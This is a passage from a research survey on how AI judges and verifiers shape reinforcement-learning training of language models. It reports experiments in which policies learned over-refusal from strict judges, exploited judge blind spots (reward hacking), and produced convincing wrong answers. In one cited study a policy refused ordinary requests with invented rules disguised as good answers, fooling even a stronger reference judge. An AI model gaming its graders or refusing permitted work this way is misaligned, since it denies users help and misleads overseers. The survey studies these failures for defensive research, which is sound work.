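AI judges regularly give wrong scores, and each one that is accepted breaks the condition that a truthful monitor never shows a wrong reward. Pessimism does not protect against these errors because it applies only to rewards that the agent has not seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy and adversarial rewards to future work.

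The model also assumes that a true reward exists behind every ⊥. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who leaves the room but would have given the same rewards if they had stayed. This assumption fits a crashed test suite well, since the program's correctness doesn't depend on whether the tests run. It also fits a factual claim that the judge lacks the evidence to check.

It does not describe questions with no settled answer, such as some of the toxicity ratings discussed earlier, because they have no hidden reward. A reward model would still assign one, based on cases that do have answers. The minimax policy would assign the lowest possible reward, which would teach the model being trained to avoid contested questions, although nothing suggests that its output is bad.

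A developer can make such a case fit by defining the reward differently, for instance as the share of raters who would find the output acceptable. An output that 60% of them would accept then has a true reward of 0.6, and more ratings give a better estimate. But that reward measures how widely people accept an output, and the developer still has to decide whose ratings count.

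## What a policy learns when a judge's doubt counts as a rejection

Many training systems don't record a judge's doubt. The judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and the software gives a reward of 1 if the estimate is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. If the threshold is high, an answer rated 96% likely to be correct can get the same 0 as an obvious mistake.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance measured how a policy changes when a judge's uncertainty counts as a rejection. In 814 runs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". Only the policy could abstain, not the judges.

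### How a judge becomes strict

In a typical run, the researchers trained the policy with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, then tested it on about 750 new ones. The reward was 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 if the policy said "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the chance of acceptance is above one half.

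The graders included an answer key, five reference-free judges of about the same size as the policies, and a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. At the default threshold of 0.5, the small judges accepted many wrong answers, and most policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. One setting accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and two stricter ones accepted about 50% and 35% of the untrained policy's answers. These are the results for Llama with the Qwen3.5-9B judge on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, from which the researchers took those with the best-known subjects:

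| Judge's threshold | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Llama says "I don't know" to new questions | Former-state capitals Llama knew but now refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 13% | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.80 (accepts as many as the key) | 26% | 18% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.94 (accepts about 50%) | 42% | 6% | 48% | 88% |
| 0.98 (accepts about 35%) | 56% | 2% | 61% | 98% |

Some wrong rejections are unavoidable. Before training, 83% of Llama's answers were right. A judge that accepts only 37% of all answers must reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83, or about 55%, of the right ones, even if every answer it accepts is right. But the judge's beliefs determine which right answers it rejects.

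### The lost capitals

Llama's training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, but the judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, below the 98% threshold.

Under GRPO, such a rejection pushes the policy toward refusing. Suppose seven rollouts answer "Rome" and one says "I don't know". If the judge rejects "Rome", each "Rome" gets a reward of 0 and the refusal gets 0.5, so their advantages are −0.38 and +2.65. If the judge accepts "Rome", the signs are reversed.

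To see how far this spread, Yue and Vance wrote questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly answered 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 of the present-day ones. After training, it refused 98% of those 187, including the questions about the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but only 1% of the present-day ones. Of the questions the Qwen policy had answered correctly before training, it refused 82% of those about former states and 4% of those about present-day ones.

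The judge's strictness alone explains part of this. When the researchers used the answer key but rejected right answers at random, policies that said "I don't know" about as often as the judge-trained ones refused 54% of the questions about former-state capitals with Llama and 18% with Qwen. The rest of the effect came from which answers the judge rejected.

The policy's rule was also cruder than the judge's. Of the capitals Llama knew, OLMo-2, another of the small judges, would have rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones. The policy has no judge to consult on a new question, so it can use only the question and its own confidence. Further experiments fit this explanation. When rejections were concentrated on certain types of question, their effect on new questions was more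 than three quarters of their effect on training questions. Rejecting a random half of every type had almost no specific effect on new questions.

The same thing happened with a second category, questions such as "In what country is X?", where the judges often rejected right answers. Policies trained with the four strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly and almost unanimously before training. Policies trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

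### Changing only twelve verdicts

To test whether a few training answers really decided the fate of the whole category, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts onto the training questions and removed the judge. They then set the verdicts on the 12 former-state answers by hand and left the rest of the grading scheme alone:

| Verdicts copied from | Rejected, of the 12 | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
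|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge, strictest setting | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| | 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen judge, accepts as many as the key | 0 | 5% | not tested |
| | 12 | 90% | not tested |

The last two columns show the share of new former-state capitals that the policy had known and now refused. Four rejections among 750 training questions were enough to make Llama refuse most of the category. The percentages are uncertain because the strict rows average only two runs each. When none of the 12 were rejected, one Llama run refused 9% and the other 54%. The lenient rows have three runs each, and the two groups are far apart, with refusal rates of 0%, 1% and 13% in one and 79%, 93% and 100% in the other.

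Systematic rejections do not always do lasting damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that rejected correct answers written in a certain format. The models stopped using the format and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect verifier. They could avoid rejections by writing the same answer differently, and they received no reward for giving up. Llama, by contrast, could not avoid rejections on questions about Yugoslavia by rewording its answers, and it received a reward of 0.5 for saying "I don't know."

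If false rejections are spread across all kinds of questions, the policy may refuse everything. On NQ-open, another question set, the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because their wording didn't match. Four of the six Qwen runs trained with that key ended up saying "I don't know" to every question. *TruthRL* (2025) reports a similar collapse after replacing an AI verifier with a rule-based one. The reported scores imply that the model refused about 96% of questions and answered almost none correctly.

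### The policy still knew the answers

To check whether training had erased the capitals, Yue and Vance blocked the tokens that begin "I don't know" and similar replies. Forced to answer, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused to answer about after training with the four strict judges, and Qwen did so for 90%. Most of these answers were the same as before training, so the judges had changed how often the models answered far more than their ability to name the capitals.

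The four Qwen runs that refused every question on NQ-open were exceptions. When forced to answer, they got only 4% of questions right, compared with 26% before training.

### Why overall scores hide the loss

Only 11 of the 750 new PopQA questions were about former-state capitals that Llama knew. Refusing all 11 would raise its overall refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points, which other changes can easily cancel out. In the experiment with the lenient copied verdicts, Llama said "I don't know" to 8% of new questions when the grader accepted the 12 answers and to 6% when it rejected them, although the second group had lost 90% of the category.

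Training with the strict judges also shifted refusals from some kinds of question to others without increasing the total. These policies withheld known answers on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. Comparing overall accuracy and refusal rates would not have revealed the shift.

Developers can see the loss if they count by category. Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, they collect the answers the untrained policy gives almost every time, have the judge score them, and look for kinds of question where it rejects most of them. For Llama, this count roughly predicted which categories would suffer at the two strictest settings, but not at the setting that matched the answer key. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes another check, in which developers reword a correct answer without changing its meaning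 and see whether the verifier rejects it. That can reveal problems with format, but it would probably miss a doubt about former states.

### A vote of five judges

A majority vote did not prevent the loss, because the judges tended to doubt the same answers. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. At the strictest setting, a majority of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers. The resulting policies refused to give 95% of the known former-state capitals with Llama and 85% with Qwen. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similar overlap in a panel of ten judges, whose votes provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes.

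The majority vote still separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, so its threshold might not need to be so strict. At a threshold where it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at the 50% setting, it would have rejected two to four of the 12 answers, compared with four to eight for the single judges. Yue and Vance did not train a policy with this looser vote.

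### The policy's own vote as grader

The researchers also tried a grader with no judge and no answer key. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, the grader treated the shared answer as correct. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know."

They scored the policies with the training reward, computed from the true answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaged over both models and three datasets, policies trained on their own vote scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The policies trained on their own vote also answered most of the questions about capitals, refusing 11% with Llama and 9% with Qwen.

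This works because policies learned little from better graders' knowledge. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with its untrained version, which refused equally often, on the questions where its 32 samples agreed least. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) likewise argues that such comparisons are fair only at equal answer rates. The policy trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below its untrained version, and the one trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above. Training with better graders corrected about one more answer in a hundred than training on the policy's own vote. Training mostly taught the policy to do in one attempt what it could already do with 32 samples.

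The vote fails if the policy is too confident. For Qwen on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, answers that 20 to 25 samples agreed on were right only 47% of the time, and the trained policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 samples to agree fixed this, but finding the right number requires some labeled answers. A vote that is too strict makes the policy refuse too often. When all 32 samples had to agree, Llama refused 59% of the questions about capitals.

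It also matters that the votes were fixed before training. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on hard math problems using its own current majority answers, nearly all of which were wrong. Its answers came to agree with each other almost completely, while its accuracy fell to zero.

### What might change if the judge could abstain

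Suppose the judge accepted answers it scored above 0.98, rejected those below 0.5 and abstained in between. At the rates in the first table, it would abstain on about 44 of every 100 answers from untrained Llama. About 36 of those 44 would be right, but the strict threshold treated all 44 as wrong.

Treating the judge's doubt as neutral would remove the push toward refusing in the example with seven "Romes". If the software drops those answers, only "I don't know" is left, with nothing to compare it with. If it scores them 0.5, all eight rewards are equal. Either way, the policy learns nothing from the group.

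A neutral treatment could therefore plausibly have saved some of the capitals, but Yue and Vance did not test one. Their experiment with the 12 answers compared rejection with acceptance, so the fall from 90% to 5% cannot show what leaving the answers unscored would do. Even leaving doubtful answers unscored may not be enough. If a group contains four unscored right answers, two rejected wrong ones and two refusals, the refusals still get a positive advantage, and the policy moves toward refusing a question it usually gets right.

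The closest evidence is in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small model on a mix of questions that were easy or hard for it, penalizing wrong answers and giving 0 for abstaining. Within ten steps, the model almost stopped answering easy questions, although it still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. So withholding a signal can stop refusals from spreading to easy questions. But their grader knew the right answers, and the signal they removed came from questions the model often got wrong, rather than questions a judge was unsure about.

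A neutral treatment also has a drawback, because the policy would no longer be penalized for the doubtful answers that are wrong, which would be about 8 of the 44. Yue and Vance found a similar problem when they left the judges at the default threshold and raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. This caused no extra loss of former-state capitals compared with the answer key, but the Qwen policy gave twice as many wrong answers with the Qwen judge as with the key.

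These results come from small models, short factual questions and essentially one reward scheme, with a penalty that kept the policies close to their original behavior. Tests on three even smaller models found the same kind of spread, but weaker. The researchers also looked for a similar effect in open-ended requests, where a policy can refuse to help. The judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in particular categories, so a policy had no shared doubt to learn, and the researchers did not train one.

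## Whether policies exploit what the judge cannot assess

The policies in the last section lost reward when a judge doubted their correct answers. A policy can also gain from a judge's limits. It can produce wrong outputs that the judge accepts, or outputs on which the judge abstains if the training software treats an abstention better than a rejection.

How a policy can exploit an evaluator depends on how the evaluator handles cases it cannot check. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a model that decides whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it gives a counterexample, which a program can check. If it answers "correct", the reward can only run tests, so it rewards the model for calling a function correct whenever the tests miss a bug. An evaluator that abstained whenever its tests found nothing would stop rewarding these wrong answers. But many "correct" verdicts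 would then have no reward, and the effect on the policy would depend on how the software handled them.

Researchers have documented the first route many times. No published experiment appears to have tested the second directly, by training a policy against an AI judge that can abstain and measuring whether the policy learns to cause abstentions. The nearest evidence comes from outputs too long to score and from a reward that did not depend on whether the model answered the question.

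### Why random errors do less harm than systematic ones

Some experiments suggest that moderate rates of evaluator error do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and, with a set probability, reversed every test result in a group of rollouts, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. At reversal rates up to 20%, the policy's average score on uncorrupted tests stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 it reached when trained without reversals. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

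The way GRPO compares rollouts explains much of this tolerance. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage is 0.6 times its correct value (0.8 − 0.2), so the policy still tends to move in the right direction. At 50%, the correct and reversed advantages cancel out. Reversing the results of individual rollouts did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the best score averaged 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing whole groups.

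Random errors also give the policy nothing to exploit. Egashira and colleagues call a verifier's errors random if their probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the prompt or the output. Suppose two verifiers each accept every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. The first picks the 10% at random, so any wrong answer earns a reward of 0.1 on average, and the policy can raise its reward only by giving more right answers. The second accepts every wrong answer of one type, which makes up 10% of the policy's wrong answers at the start. Answers of that type earn as much as right ones, and if the policy shifts toward them, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts can rise from 10% to 100%.

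Egashira and colleagues observed this exploitation in training on arithmetic problems with verifiers that had built-in flaws. Moderate random errors only slowed training. One flawed verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the policy stopped improving because almost all its outputs got the same reward. Other verifiers accepted any output that contained a particular word. "Certainly" led to polite openings followed by mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy leveled off lower than usual. "Python" led the model to write imitation code with a made-up result, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi.

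A verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one with a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse policy, apparently because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

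Some systematic errors are fairly harmless because the policy cannot produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where incomplete test suites inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on held-out problems barely changed and the inflation did not grow over 800 steps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes the persistent errors of real test suites from the random errors that most robustness studies inject.

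AI judges are likely to make systematic errors, so the tolerance for random noise is weak evidence about training with them. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the policy's score then fell to 0.652 by the end of training, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. That looks like reward hacking, though the researchers did only one run per judge and could not isolate the cause. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison, in which both an exact verifier and a flawed one scored every rollout. Training against one type of optimistic verifier reduced the true reward in every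 replication, and training against a second type reduced it even more.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model gave four answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it to make the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones, and ran the whole process twice. The model had to answer without thinking step by step, which kept its accuracy low, and Zhou measured that accuracy with a hidden answer key.

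After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to new problems, up from 72%, but only 20% of the answers were correct, compared with 21% before training. The version of the judge from before training also accepted many more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, so the rise was not only due to the judge becoming more lenient. The new wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key, acceptance did not become inflated and accuracy rose by about three points.

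A larger judge or one from another company might be expected to notice the errors. Zhou had several judges evaluate the same policy's wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before the first round of training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
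| Panel of three model families, if unanimous | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect on the panel. Across three runs, the panel unanimously accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average after training.

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges assess how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that misleads one tends to mislead the others. Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. It also raised the acceptance rate of a 14-billion-parameter judge that had no part in training from 56% to 85%. When Zhou told the original judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if it was uncertain, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. That instruction is similar to an option to abstain, so the result suggests that such an option would catch few of these errors.

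The judge did much better when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, accepting only 1.2% of the wrong answers. It could see the policy's answer throughout, so the improvement came from writing its own answer first. A judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer did about as well, and still accepted 97% of right answers. When Zhou used this second method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

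The method works because a judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of false acceptance therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. But the judge must be able to solve the problem. On programming tasks, committing to its own answer first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that software can compare exactly, which rules out essays and most advice. When the judge cannot solve a problem, its failed attempt would at least be a reason to abstain, but Zhou did not test that.

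The size of the effect depends on how often the policy is wrong. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, since only wrong answers can be accepted by mistake. When the policy could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap was only about 9 percentage points. Chance also matters, as acceptance became inflated in three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both policy and judge.

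### Predicting which flaw training will amplify

A judge can have many flaws that a policy never uses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin investigated which ones training amplifies in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026). Their judges could see the correct answers to math problems, yet several accepted replies with no mathematical content, such as a bare claim to be correct. The researchers predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure:

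exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

For example, suppose a policy produces 256 outputs per training step. If 4% of them contain a pattern that the judge accepts 30% of the time, that pattern is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of outputs and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The first pattern should spread sooner, even though the judge is much more likely to accept the second when it appears.

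The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced such patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 outputs. The researchers therefore added 14 patterns in varying amounts to a short round of fine-tuning before they trained the policy with GRPO. In 12 of 36 runs, the policy came to exploit at least one pattern. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The first was the pattern that the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often in only two.

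The researchers set a threshold using four of the seven judges, then tested the method on the other three. The threshold was the lowest exposure at which a pattern had spread with the first four judges, about 1.9 rewards per step. It correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit the judge in eight of nine new runs. In the five runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure always came first. In six further runs with only two patterns each, the pattern with the higher exposure also came first every time.

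A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge classified 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, yet the policy exploited it on hard problems in all three runs. Another classified only 93.3% correctly, but the policy exploited it in one of three runs, because that judge accepted the empty patterns less often.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO gives an accepted output a larger advantage when the rest of its group fails. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of outputs on hard problems, which gave an accepted output an advantage of roughly 1.8. On easy problems they accepted about 65%, so the advantage was only about 0.7, and the policy could also earn rewards by answering correctly.

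Blocking a known flaw gave little protection. In two runs, the researchers automatically rejected the pattern that had previously spread first, and another took over with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. In several runs, that pattern later gave way to one the judge accepted more often.

These results show which flaw comes to dominate once a policy produces several, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The policies without added patterns never exploited a judge within 300 steps. Larger policies may also find flaws outside the 14 known types, and nobody can calculate the exposure of a pattern they have not thought of.

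### When the stronger judge is misled too

A developer might use a cheap judge for training and a stronger one to check the result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on general requests, which have no answer key. The reference judge was a large model, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train the policies. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

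Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually showed the usual pattern of reward hacking. Its score from the training judge approached 9, while its score from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed much better, because the reference judge also gave them increasingly high scores.

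The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, justified the refusals with invented rules, and added text that made the refusals look like good answers. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target this behavior, but the judge still failed to detect it.

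The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the policy's outputs above those of a baseline model 89.6% of the time. That placed this small model just below OpenAI's o3, at 92.4%, and above several other much stronger models. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A similar policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The policies based on Qwen models were less successful.

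Standard tests of the judges did not predict which one would lead to a policy that the reference judge rated highly. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed slightly more closely with the reference judge than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9 on a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect agreement), but only the reasoning judge led to such a policy.

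The reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the policies no longer scored highly with the reference judge. The smaller judges may have picked up the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so that a policy trained against one also learned to mislead the other. This would not fully explain why the policies also succeeded with GPT-4.1, which none of the judges had imitated.

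Abstention would not have caught these outputs because neither judge detected a reason for uncertainty. A system that consults a stronger judge only when the first one abstains would not have sent them on, and the stronger judge would have approved them anyway. Moya and colleagues proved that training logs alone would not reveal such errors either. Debate is a separate remedy, in which an opposing model might point out the deception.

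### Outputs that avoid a verdict

The closest test of the second route involves outputs that a length limit cuts off before their final answer. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In a closely related run, about 40% of outputs initially reached the limit. The researchers compared three treatments:

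| Treatment of cut-off outputs | Share cut off | Accuracy of finished outputs | Accuracy of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Remove them from the loss but keep their zeros in the group mean | Fell more slowly | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Drop them entirely | Rose | Rose | Fell |

In the last row, accuracy rose among the scored outputs while their number fell, which matches the A/J incentive derived earlier. He and colleagues write that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking". The first row shows the opposite pressure. The policy learned from scores of 0 to finish in time, which at first made it less accurate.

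With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which most outputs did not reach, all three treatments led to the same accuracy on a competition test, so the policy had not become worse at math. Accuracy fell under the shorter limit because the policy left more problems unfinished. It is unclear whether the policy was avoiding rejections. Longer reasoning may simply have been more accurate when it fit within the limit, and dropping the unfinished outputs removed the penalty for running over.

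Other experiments with length limits partly agree. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that outputs grew faster, and ended up closer to the limit, when the software excluded more of the outputs that were cut off. In *Part I* (2025), excluding cut-off outputs led to longer outputs with a limit of 20,000 tokens, but brought substantial benefits with a limit of 8,000. The harm He and colleagues found at a similar limit is therefore not inevitable.

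An AI judge's abstentions may be harder to exploit than a length limit. Any policy can exceed a limit by writing more, but it would have to learn what makes a judge abstain. It might learn this quickly, though, because judges often abstain on ordinary outputs, whereas Lyu and colleagues had to add their patterns by hand because the policy almost never produced them. Jung and colleagues' system abstained on more than a third of its Chatbot Arena cases. But the policy can exploit only abstentions that depend on its answer and not just on the prompt.

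A different experiment shows how far a policy will go in avoiding an answer when its reward allows it. In *Better Call Reward*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. They then tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 90.0% | 10.9% |
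| Correct, among those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Correct, among all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |

The model had learned to write long texts that were full of citations but never answered yes or no, and 89.3% of the citations were implausible in form. Sahoo and Shenk describe the collapse as strategic and point to the higher accuracy on answered questions as evidence that the model could still do the task. That evidence is weak because it rests on only 35 answers out of 320 (10.9%), of which 23 were right. The 95% interval for that accuracy runs from about 49% to 79%, so accuracy may not have risen at all. The questions the model still answered may also have been easier.

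In this experiment, only the policy abstained. The reward scored every output without checking whether it contained an answer, so it wrongly rewarded non-answers with many citations. The experiment is therefore an example of the first route, although its outputs resemble those expected from the second. It also shows that accuracy among answered questions can be misleading, since that figure rose by ten percentage points while the number of correct answers fell from 160 to 23.

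At least one paper, *VeriCUA* (2026), reports how often a judge's verdicts stayed unresolved during training. The judge evaluates agents that operate software through its graphical interface, and it can request extra checks before it decides. Its verdict remained "uncertain" for 1.9% of outputs when the researchers relied on a prompt and 0.4% when they trained the judge. At these rates, a policy would have few uncertain verdicts to exploit, but the experiment compared two judges and did not test whether the policy learned to cause uncertainty.

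In a direct test, researchers would train the same policy against the same judge several times and change only how the software treats abstentions. They would also need the correct answers for outputs on which the judge abstained. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a rising abstention rate meant that the policy was hiding its mistakes or that it had started to give good answers the judge could not follow.

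## Escalation and audits during training

When an evaluator cannot assess an output, the training system can escalate it to a stronger or more expensive evaluator. Escalation depends on the first evaluator detecting its own uncertainty. Audits can also check outputs that the first evaluator judged confidently, so they do not depend on that detection.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

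*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with a slower but more accurate AI judge, DeepSeek-R1. The reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned from about 6,800 human comparisons. It takes a prompt with two responses and returns one number, which is positive if it ranks the first response higher and negative if it ranks the second higher.

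The researchers chose a model that scores pairs because uncertainty about single scores is hard to interpret. Human comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If one reward model scores every response to a prompt 5 points higher than another, all their scores differ even though they predict the same result for every comparison.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers estimated how far a new comparison is from the training data. The network turns each comparison into a list of numbers, φ. After training, the researchers ran the training data through the network once more and computed a matrix Σ that records which kinds of φ were common. The uncertainty of a new comparison is:

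u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

The constant λ was 10. For a comparison that resembles many training examples, φᵀΣφ is close to 0 and u is close to 1. For an unfamiliar comparison, u is larger.

A reward model may predict a close call because people would disagree about the two responses, or it may be unreliable because its training data contained nothing similar. Only unfamiliarity raises u. Xu and colleagues use u alone to decide when to escalate to a stronger judge, because a stronger judge cannot do much about real disagreement between people.

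If u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the responses. It picks one of them, or reports that it cannot tell the difference. The software converts a preference into +2 or −2 and "cannot tell" into 0. These numbers then replace the reward model's own. An output's advantage is its average difference from the other outputs for the same prompt:

advantage of output i = average of the differences between i and each other output

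Suppose the policy produces four outputs, and the reward model is confident that A is better than B by 0.6 and better than C by 0.3. It is uncertain about A and D. These are the possible results for A:

| Verdict on A and D | Difference | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's own estimate | +0.1 | +0.33 |
| Judge prefers A | +2 | +0.97 |
| Judge prefers D | −2 | −0.37 |
| Judge cannot tell | 0 | +0.30 |
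| Comparison left out | none | +0.45 |

In this invented example, one verdict from the judge outweighs two from the reward model. In the table, the system also treats the judge's "cannot tell" as a tie, and this zero pulls A's advantage toward the middle. Christiano and colleagues instead left such comparisons out of their data.

### What the stronger judge adds

Xu and colleagues tested the combination on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons with known answers. As a baseline, they sent the same number of comparisons to the judge but chose them at random:

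| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty was better than choosing them at random at every level. But the judge takes longer on uncertain comparisons, so the number of calls somewhat understates the time this method needs. On RewardBench, an easier test, the judge needed about the same time for the most uncertain 24.1% of comparisons (540 seconds in total) as for a random 42.5% (541 seconds). Accuracy was 90.6% with the uncertain ones and 89.1% with the random ones. This gain of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than the 2.4 points found at the 24.1% level when both methods made the same number of calls.

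The last two rows of the table also show errors that this kind of escalation misses. When the judge handled only the most uncertain 44.1% of comparisons, accuracy was 6.2 points lower than when it handled all of them. The judge decided the uncertain comparisons in both cases, so if its verdicts are stable, the whole gap comes from the comparisons left to the reward model because it seemed reliable on them. On the hardest comparisons, which test whether a model can ignore writing style, the gap was 13.6 points. A reward model that learned to favor a certain style from its training data will probably have low uncertainty when that style misleads it, because the style is familiar.

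The benefits for a trained policy were smaller. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 19,456 prompts with four responses each, which gave about 117,000 comparisons:

| Reward during training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Judge on 18.3% of comparisons, by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
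| Judge on 17.5% of comparisons, at random | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

The first two columns show how often another AI judge preferred the policy's responses to those of a GPT-4 model. The differences favor escalation by uncertainty, but the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points in each direction and overlap. On MT-Bench, a policy trained with the judge on a random 6.4% of comparisons also scored 7.71. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy with the judge on every comparison, so it is unclear how much improvement was possible.

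### Accept, appeal or abstain

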